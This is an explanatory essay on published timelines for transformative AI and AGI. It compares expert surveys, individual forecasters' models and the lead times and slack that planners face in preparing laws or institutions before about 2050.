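# How far away is 2050? Forecast horizons for transformative AI and planning for work with long lead times

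## How far away 2050 is, and how planners judge near and far

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Published forecasts of its arrival range from the next year or two to well into the next century, and many centre on the years around 2050. Governments, funders and researchers who want laws, institutions or technical safeguards in place beforehand have to plan without knowing when it will arrive, and some of the projects they are considering could take decades to finish.

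Those long projects make it hard to say whether 2050 is far away. Twenty-three years is plenty of time to write a book, but it might be too little to negotiate a treaty, bring it into force and build an inspectorate that rival governments trust. People who disagree about whether 2050 is "soon" often have different work in mind, or just use the word differently.

### The basic terms

Definitions of transformative AI vary. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative once it dramatically changes civilisation as a whole. His essay, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, offers some rough tests: the AI could take over from humanity if its aims diverged from human ones, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

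These tests could be met years apart, and none is easy to check. A planner could swap them for something more measurable, such as the year in which AI can do 99% of the jobs people now do remotely. But the planner would then also have to forecast how that year relates to the deadline they care about. The measurable year may also depend on a side issue, such as whether the law reserves the last 1% of remote jobs for humans.

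Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, such as a single system that could fill in for an accountant, a patent lawyer or almost anyone else who works at a desk. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than its abilities, and AGI may arrive some time before that effect. Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects such a delay because companies will not deploy AGI everywhere at once and it will not immediately remove limits in infrastructure and supply chains.

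Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud, but as they climb through thickening mist they will never agree on exactly when they entered it. People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but grants that the point is debatable.

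A timeline is a forecast of when a named AI milestone will arrive. Useful timelines spread probabilities over years, such as "a 25% chance by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2041". The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, so a forecast made today about the start of 2050 has a horizon of 23 years. The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

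A forecaster's 80% interval runs from the date by which they give a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they give a 90% chance. Kokotajlo's runs from 2027 to some year after 2050, which is surprisingly wide for someone known for short timelines, and it still leaves a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an interval from 3 to 100 years. In both cases, a single date leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. For example, Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

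Lead time is the time from deciding to start something until it has its intended effect. Ord estimates about five years for a book, including planning, getting a book deal, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to act on it. Slack is the time until someone needs the result, minus the lead time. A book that must have its effect by the start of 2038, 11 years from now, has about six years of slack.

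### The distance on the calendar

The first day of 2050 is 23 years and about four weeks away from early December 2026. The same span back reaches late 2003, a few months before Facebook opened and more than three years before the first iPhone. A child born this month will be 23 when 2050 begins. Before then, Americans will hold six presidential elections, from 2028 to 2048, and eleven House elections.

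"By 2050" can mean by the first day of the year or by the last. The figures here run to 1 January 2050 because the difference can matter for a project with less than a year of slack, though it hardly matters for a median with decades of uncertainty around it.

Political terms are often a better unit than years for anyone whose work depends on who holds office. Ord's conversion of Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms, published by Forethought, gives a 28% chance of arrival in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% across all later terms. Ord imagines a policymaker summing this up as having no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or "6 presidential terms from now". A minister who heard only "2030" would expect a much narrower range of dates.

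Planners can also judge distance by how much the world changes along the way. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before 2026, and that the invasion of Ukraine and a global pandemic both happened in those nine years. In another nine, there could be different leading AI companies, double-digit unemployment or a Chinese lead in chips. The time to 2050 is two and a half times as long. A plan that relies on today's companies and office-holders will probably be out of date well before then, even if its goal is still worth pursuing.

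### Near and far by convention

There is no general rule for where the near future ends. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, counts a forecast as long-range if it looks at least ten years ahead. The EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry gives the same figure but notes that there is no generally agreed definition. By this convention 2050 is long-range, since it is at least twenty years away.

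Researchers who score political forecasts work with shorter time spans. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about events 1 to 25 years ahead, but few of the longer-range forecasts could be scored by the time he published the results in 2005. According to Muehlhauser, "short-term" in that study therefore meant one to two years and "long-term" usually meant three to five. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. A date 23 years off is several times further away than the events in the 2005 study's "long-term" results usually were.

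At the other extreme, the UN climate panel calls 2021–2040 the near term, 2041–2060 the mid-term and 2081–2100 the long term, which puts 2050 about halfway through the mid-term. These long periods suit the subject because the atmosphere responds slowly, and a power station or sea wall approved today may still be standing in 2080.

Writers on AI have used both kinds of scale, sometimes for the same number of years. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the future into AI "soon", within two decades, and AI "later", in the five or so decades after that. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) used "short" for the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027, "medium" for 2035 and "long" for 2045. When that note came out in January 2026,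 the end of 2045 was just under 20 years away, which is at the outer edge of Cotton-Barratt's "soon".

The two milestones differ, since Cotton-Barratt had in mind roughly human-level general intelligence and not automated AI research, but that difference cannot explain the whole shift in vocabulary. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought the later period much likelier than the sooner one, so "soon" described the early tail of people's expectations. By 2026, forecasts had moved earlier and the wording had changed with them, so that twenty years was on the late side of the debate. Shiller, however, describes an estimate that runs to 2050 as one about the "near future".

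Labels like these are still useful if the person who draws the line has a reason for drawing it there. Cotton-Barratt called the 20-year cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" but said it came from an impression of when different strategies start to make sense. If AI is coming soon, people should work directly on the technical problem. If it is coming later, they may do more good by drawing others into the field, which could take decades to produce results. Forethought's labels also separate periods by what someone could finish in time. Outreach to school pupils and students, for example, looks much less valuable if automated AI research arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

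### How long timelines became short

The best-known account of this change in vocabulary is Helen Toner's "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (2025), which opened the newsletter *Rising Tide* on 1 April 2025. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes about what she calls "advanced" or "human-level" AI. She avoids "AGI" because experts use it in too many different ways, and welcomes the vagueness of "human-level" because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

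According to Toner, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines held that extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. This was a bold claim that needed a lot of defending. Toner cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the probability of such AI by 2036 was above 10%. People with long timelines answered that they saw no evidence of very advanced AI coming in, say, the next 30 years, and that attention should go to the bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions that existing systems were already causing.

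By 2025, many of the firmest proponents of long timelines were saying that AI would reach human level in 10 or 20 years, according to Ord's summary of the essay for Forethought, and proponents of short timelines had moved to five years or less. Ord's example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Erdil has said that most people in the world would find such a date aggressive, while most people in the AI field have much shorter timelines.

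A reader of Toner's essay made a related objection, that long timelines had shrunk among the people Toner knew in technology circles but not everywhere. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader allowed that the physicists might not have known the latest AI, or that the AI people might not have known how hard physics is. One anecdote from early 2025 cannot show which explanation is right, and AI has since produced proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which makes the physicists' confidence harder to share. But the objection to the word "long" stands. In this literature it means long by the standards of a small and well-informed group, and a planner who uses it with a parliamentary committee should expect the committee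 to understand it differently.

In Toner's history, the old short-timelines camp wanted to start preparing at once, with AI 10 to 20 years off, because research, international agreement and better security at AI companies "could take years or decades". If they were right, the same reasoning now applies to people with *long* timelines, since many of them expect AI in 10 to 20 years. Someone who expects AI in 2045 and believes that the necessary institutions take 20 years to build has no more time to spare than the short-timelines camp had in 2015.

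2050 is 23 years away, which is slightly beyond what used to count as a short timeline and within the 30 years in which people with long timelines expected no transformative AI. A forecast of 2050 now sounds relaxed, though one that left about as many years for work would once have sounded alarming.

### How far ahead people can picture

2050 seems remote partly because people have trouble imagining that far ahead. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports a web survey of 572 people from 24 countries. On hearing the word "future", respondents thought of a point 15 years ahead on average, with a median of 10 years. Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years.

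Tonn and Conrad (2007), in *Thinking About the Future*, analysed the same responses in more detail. Respondents had rated how clearly they could imagine ten periods, from the coming year to more than a thousand years ahead, on a scale from 1 (very clearly) to 4 (not at all clearly). They could imagine the future clearly up to two to five years out. Clarity fell markedly at around 10 to 20 years and kept falling after that. People who could imagine the future better also thought about it more often, though the correlation was modest (0.29).

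The sample was far from representative. The researchers emailed the survey to their own contacts and to mailing lists and asked recipients to pass it on. Three-quarters of those who answered were American, and 45% had a postgraduate degree. Tonn and Conrad warn that the percentages describe only the sample. Answers also varied widely. The standard deviation for the meaning of "future" was 21 years, larger than the mean, so a minority must have meant very distant dates.

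People completed the survey between January and April 2004, almost exactly as long ago as 2050 is ahead. Respondents could not picture the future beyond a point somewhere between 2019 and 2024, the years in which language models became a mass product. The future they could not picture arrived within the ordinary time it takes to prepare a field of research or a piece of legislation.

A later and larger survey, the Institute for the Future's *The American Future Gap Survey* from April 2017, measured how often people think about distant dates rather than how clearly they see them. It covered more than 2,800 American adults online. It found that 27% rarely or never thought about their lives five years ahead, and 53% rarely or never thought about their lives 30 years ahead. For events 10 years out, 36% said they never thought about them. Close to half of these adults therefore gave some thought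 to a horizon longer than the one to 2050.

People can care about a future they can't picture clearly. Tonn and Conrad's respondents wanted humanity to plan actively for most periods out to more than a hundred years, far beyond what they could visualise. They also worried more about the middle and long term than about the near term. If this holds more widely, the difficulty with 2050 is that people struggle to name concrete things to do about it this year.

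Experts who make quantitative projections also become less certain, though a little further out. Shiller, writing in late 2025, thought that current trends would probably continue to 2030 without too much doubt. After that, 2035 depends on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035. The 2040s and 2050s are even harder to predict, and AGI could change every trend along the way. This uncertainty is a good reason to put wide intervals around any forecast for 2050, but it doesn't affect how long a treaty takes.

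### Slack as the planner's measure

For a planner, then, a date is near if little slack remains before it. The arithmetic is one subtraction:

slack = (date of need − today) − lead time

An example from an online discussion of AI risk shows how a later deadline can be more urgent than an earlier one. A cook wants coffee in 15 minutes and bread in an hour. The coffee takes 10 minutes to brew, so it has 5 minutes of slack. The bread will be ready in time only if the oven starts heating now, so it has none. If the cook ignores the coffee for 5 minutes, it becomes urgent too. Project managers, some of whom call slack "float", find such cases with critical path analysis, which traces the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date.

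The table applies the subtraction to the start of 2030 (Kokotajlo's median year), 2038 (Ord's) and 2050. The five-year lead time fits Ord's estimate for a book, and the other two are only illustrative.

| Lead time | Slack if needed by 2030 (3 years away) | Slack if needed by 2038 (11 years away) | Slack if needed by 2050 (23 years away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −2 years | 6 years | 18 years |
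| 15 years | −12 years | −4 years | 8 years |
| 25 years | −22 years | −14 years | −2 years |

A 25-year project started now would be late for all three dates, including 2050. A five-year project could wait until the 2040s if 2050 were certain, but it isn't. A zero in the table also counts as late, because almost every project is delayed at some point. Each year that the work doesn't start lowers every figure in the table by one year, unless someone finds a way to do the work faster.

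The date of need can also fall before the date of arrival. Forethought chose the threshold in its essay because most plans ought to pay off before that point, and those that pay off later are likely to be seriously disrupted. A licensing regime for transformative AI, for example, would have to be running before the first system that needed a licence. If regulators wanted three years of practice on weaker systems, a forecast of 2050 would give a date of need of 2047, and the slack in the 15-year row would fall from eight years to five.

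In 2014, contributors to another online forum argued over a wait almost exactly as long as the one until 2050. One, writing about AI safety research, said that most of the risk was still 25 to 35 years away and added, "That is a long time". Another asked, "Is it really?" The second writer argued that if AI might come in either 10 years or 50, and most of the research will happen more than 20 years from now, then someone who works today contributes a larger share of the total effort if AI comes early.

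According to the reply, early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones to those who follow, so the two effects should cancel out. The reply included an exception for fields in which early work attracts later work, since an early start then speeds up all the work that follows, but expressed doubt that AI safety was such a field. A further argument in the reply was that work done decades before a risk appears is worth less.

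These arguments are about the value of early work. They don't settle whether 25 to 35 years is a long time, which depends on how long the work takes. The range is long for a five-year project, but its nearer end is already too close for a 30-year one. Counted from 2014, the range runs from 2039 to 2049. Twelve years have passed since 2014, so a 25-year project that has not yet begun will finish after 2049.

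Because the date of arrival is uncertain, slack is uncertain too, and a planner who subtracts a lead time from a median date misses that uncertainty. Ord's book would have six years to spare if transformative AI arrived at the median date of 2038. But Ord also gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within the next five years, in which case the book would come out too late.

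## Reading the forecasts that point to mid-century, and those that do not

A planner who wants a full range of dates rather than a single median will find that the published ranges differ by decades. In spring 2026, a panel of experts put a milestone it calls AGI at around 2050. A few months later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published inputs that gave a date of around 2028 for AI able to replace the programmers at a leading AI company. The two groups were forecasting different events under different conditions, so an average of their dates would not be a forecast of either event.

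### An expert panel's 2050

The most recent large forecast of this kind is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute sent out the AGI questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

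The definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better at using AI. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

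The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The "2050" in the headline is therefore a conditional forecast, one that assumes something else is true. Removing the assumption takes one multiplication:

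chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if AGI comes before 2100

| Year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These answers imply that AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them reaches it in 2057. The true curve probably flattens with time, which would make the date a year or so earlier. The superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is also 40%, so their overall median falls later than the headline date.

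The 2057 figure is only a rough guide because the institute took a separate median for each question, and the expert at the median on one may be far from the median on the other. Someone who is nearly certain of AGI this century probably also expects it early.

Which column to use depends on the plan. Planners can use the conditional dates to schedule a treaty that matters only if AGI arrives, because in the other 20% of cases nobody needs it this century. They can use the 80% to decide whether the treaty is worth the effort. The overall column is the right one for comparing the panel with other forecasts, or for telling a minister how likely AGI is by 2050.

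Panellists also forecast when more than half of LEAP's panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. A company has to release the system, people have to try it in a great many jobs, and a majority of a mixed group of experts has to be persuaded. People already argue over whether AGI is here, as Ord observes, and the argument could go on for years. LEAP is also a three-year project, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes, and nobody has yet promised to maintain a panel that could vote in 2050. A planner who cares about when the system exists should treat the panel's dates as somewhat late.

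Questions about future opinion have caused trouble for LEAP before. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, LEAP earlier asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would correctly answer 20%. The LEAP team changed the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings stood. The AGI question is better because it concerns the probability that a majority will agree, rather than the percentage who will.

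A footnote in the institute's post gives another definition, the first year a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires more skill than the 90th percentile but doesn't require the system to cover every occupation. The dates above are for the longer definition, which appears beside the results.

### Two answers from the same AI researchers

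The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), gives a similar date and a very different one. It collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, so the forecasts are two years older than the publication date suggests.

One group of respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, the point at which machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

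The median forecasts for machine intelligence and full automation are 69 years apart, though it is hard to think of an occupation that would survive once machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only respondents asked about machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

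A planner can't use the 69 years between the survey's forecasts of 2047 and 2116 as an estimate of how long deployment takes. Both groups of respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so both dates are meant to be when machines will be able to do the work, though some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, differs from the survey in describing full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability.

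The form of the question also affected the forecasts. A random half of respondents named the years by which they would give 10%, 50% and 90% chances, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Because the split was random, the two halves should not have differed in their knowledge of AI, so planners can expect the question format alone to move the result of such a survey by as much as 17 years.

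Analysts then have to combine each person's three points into a single curve for the whole group. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's answers and averaged the results. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace. Such a low rate could bias the results, though the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and the team paid people to answer. The *FAQ* reports only one clear skew on timing. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machine intelligence sooner but were less likely to respond, which would make the published date too late. Grace still recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

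AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer survey, from 2024, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 estimate is therefore best treated as opinion from late 2023 that has probably moved earlier since. Even the 2024 answers are about two years old.

The two expert surveys agree less than they seem to. LEAP's date of 2050 assumes arrival before 2100, but the AI researchers' date of 2047 does not. Without that assumption, LEAP's date is about 2057. The AI researchers gave the earlier date even though their milestone was harder, because it included physical work such as surgery and wiring a house.

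### Erdil's 20 years, and an older route to 2050

Surveys record dates but little of the reasoning behind them. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gives a fuller argument for a late date. Erdil's median forecast for the automation of remote work was 2045, then about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

Erdil's argument starts from an estimate that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do from home. Erdil takes AI revenue of that size as a sign that AI has automated this work. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil instead expects growth to slow by around 30% with each doubling, so that each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The precedent Erdil uses is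 the internet industry, whose revenue doubled roughly every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

Erdil also doubts that AI will speed up its own development enough to keep the trend going. Erdil argues that researchers do much more than write code, and that progress depends on computing power for experiments and on real-world data, which extra thinking cannot replace. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. Erdil concedes that these arguments "are not very strong", because nobody has settled how far research can proceed on thought alone.

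The last part of the case concerns how much computing power AI workers would need. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at jobs such as compiling a research report. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that human brains do well. Replacing all remote workers would then take at least as much computing power as their brains supply. If current trends in chip prices continue, spending $10 trillion a year would give the world's data centres about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

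Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used similar reasoning in a famous 2020 forecast, which estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative model by comparing it with quantities in biology. The lowest estimate was the computation one brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Several estimates in between were based on artificial networks on the scale of the brain. Cotra gave each a weight, then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when someone could afford the training run. The median was about 2050, which Cotra revised to about 2040 two years later. Because the highest estimate was 10¹⁷ times the lowest, the median depended heavily on the weights. The model is now mainly of historical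 interest, though it did a lot to make 2050 a familiar date.

### The forecasts for the next few years

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, updated its forecasts in August 2026. The first milestone it forecasts is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Later milestones are expert-level AI, for which Kokotajlo's median forecast is 2030, and then superintelligence.

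The group used to base the Automated Coder's date on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. It had grown unhappy with this method, because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to replacing the engineers. It now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. The simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, doubles at a steady rate:

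months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. A ratio of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. One study found 1.04 to 1.2, but its organisers thought the result too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4 for their own work. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from there delays the Automated Coder only to spring 2030. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten has about the same effect. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a 2050 date would require a doubling time of about five and a half years. Someone who expects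 the Automated Coder in 2050 must therefore think that the trend will break, because modest changes to the inputs don't delay it that far.

The full model combines uplift with task length and the revenue of the leading AI developer. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo supplied the guesses for all three, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. To allow for whatever the model leaves out, one member lowered its 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%, and its almost 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

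These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group adopted this assumption in August after finding that its members had been answering different questions. The panel's experts had no such instruction, and some may have allowed for regulation, war or a collapse in investment. A government deciding whether to slow AI down can use the AI Futures date as an estimate of what happens if it does nothing, but the date is too early as a prediction for anyone who expects governments to act.

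The heads of AI companies have given dates at least as early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk had forecast AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but Musk named no test, so people can still dispute whether the forecast came true. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could be five to ten years away and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin suggested "before 2030". Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave a range of one to four years, or 2027 to 2030, for credible forecasters with short timelines, including laboratory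 leaders.

People outside the companies have also moved towards early dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast questions with written rules for settling them, has shrunk from 50 years to five, counted from 2025. This holds even for versions of the question that require skill in robotics. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, half the participants expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. But the participants chose to take part, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with admitted oversimplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their answers are therefore more representative of that community than of the whole field.

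In June 2025, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made two even-odds bets about AI (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He bet that by 2028 it could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts, and that by 2032 it could learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. Patel argues that the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown more than fourfold a year, cannot keep growing at that rate after 2030, so the yearly chance of AGI should then drop sharply. Someone whose median forecast for AGI is in the early 2030s can therefore still see a serious possibility that it arrives in the 2040s.

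| Forecast | Made | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, simple model with Kokotajlo's inputs | Aug 2026 | AI replaces programmers at the leading AI company, if nobody slows development | 2028 |
| Survey described by Epoch AI | For 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | Jun 2025 | AI learns on the job like a person in any white-collar role | 2032 |
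| Erdil | Apr 2025 | All remote work automated | About 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Oct 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 (2050 if before 2100) |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Oct 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

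### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread comes from forecasters dating different milestones. A milestone that requires AI to master every occupation is reached only when AI masters the hardest one, so a single occupation can delay it for decades while everything else changes. The panel's median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert expects it by 2030. The same experts put AGI about two decades later, apparently because they see a great deal of work left between completing those tasks and outperforming nine in ten professionals in every desk job.

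A second reason the forecasts differ is the delay between AI being able to do a job and AI doing it across the economy. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after Erdil's date for the automation of remote work. Both dates come from the same person with the same general outlook, so the gap is probably mostly due to the choice of milestone. At the other extreme, the AI Futures group's first milestone could be met inside one company before most of the public noticed anything.

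The deepest disagreement is about whether AI that can do AI research will greatly speed up later progress. In a reply to Patel, Kokotajlo wrote that they roughly agreed about when AI could do taxes but disagreed about when it could learn on the job, which Kokotajlo expected by the end of 2028 and Patel by 2032. Kokotajlo reasoned that once AI can do the coding, and then the rest of AI research, advances that feel four years away would arrive within the year. Erdil thinks a shortage of computing power and data would prevent this speedup, and so gives a forecast in the 2040s.

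Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether such a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, once AI does nearly all research. The median answer was "even chance". *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters because people were drawing such different conclusions from the same measurements of AI's research skills. Planners do not have to resolve this dispute, but they should know whether a forecast assumes strong feedback, because strong feedback could make the gap between an Automated Coder and transformative AI too short to start anything new.

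Incentives are harder to weigh. The head of an AI company gains investment and recruits by predicting that its product will soon be very powerful, but has also seen models that outsiders have not. Nor can we predict a forecaster's date very well from their motives. Erdil went on to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Mechanize would benefit if investors expected that soon, yet Erdil has argued for 2045. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations they forecast. Until more of them are, it seems reasonable to treat a chief executive's date as evidence that an early arrival is possible, and to use other sources to judge how likely it is.

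Some forecasters would still disagree even if they all used the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Choosing the milestone that sets the deadline

Before looking at the dates, a planner should pick the earliest event that would make the work too late to be useful, which for many plans isn't AGI. Looking at the dates first makes it easy to settle on whichever milestone has a well-known forecast.

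A law that decides who pays when an AI system causes a disaster needs to be in force before the first disaster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, so they must expect some of these disasters to come from systems that fall short of AGI. The disaster forecast is therefore a better guide than the AGI forecast to when the law is needed.

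Rules on how AI companies use AI in their own research are needed even earlier, because they have to be working before a company hands most of that research to its models. The Automated Coder is the published milestone closest to that point. Its forecast assumes no slowdown, which is appropriate here because the rules themselves might cause one.

Income support for office workers who lose their jobs to AI depends on deployment, and people will need the money when the first few million jobs go. None of the forecasts above dates that event, but the planner can bracket it with one milestone that should come before large-scale layoffs and another that should come after them. Patel's 2032 for AI that learns on the job could serve as the early end, and Erdil's 2045 for when the last remote job becomes automatable could serve as the late end. The bracket is 13 years wide and rests on two people's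 opinions. It is still a better guide to when the benefits office needs to be ready than 2050, which is when a panel might vote that AGI has been achieved.

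## How much weight a forecast decades ahead can bear

Erdil's 2045 and the expert panel's 2050 are both about two decades away. Very few people have put a probability on a forecast that long and later had it scored. The few scores available suggest that experts can sometimes predict slow-moving subjects with well-understood causes 25 years ahead. The arrival of AGI doesn't fit that description well, and forecasts of it have moved by decades within a few years.

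### Why old predictions teach so little

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. New experiments would have been the best method, but each would take ten years or more to produce a result, so Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts instead. There were plenty, but hardly any that anyone could score properly.

Many past forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that beat people at chess. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources had different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

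Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so it is hard to judge how well calibrated they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed to be 50% sure, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. The forecasts could also rarely be compared with a simple rule, such as continuing the existing trend, so easy forecasts could look as impressive as hard ones. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts and found its results hard to learn from too.

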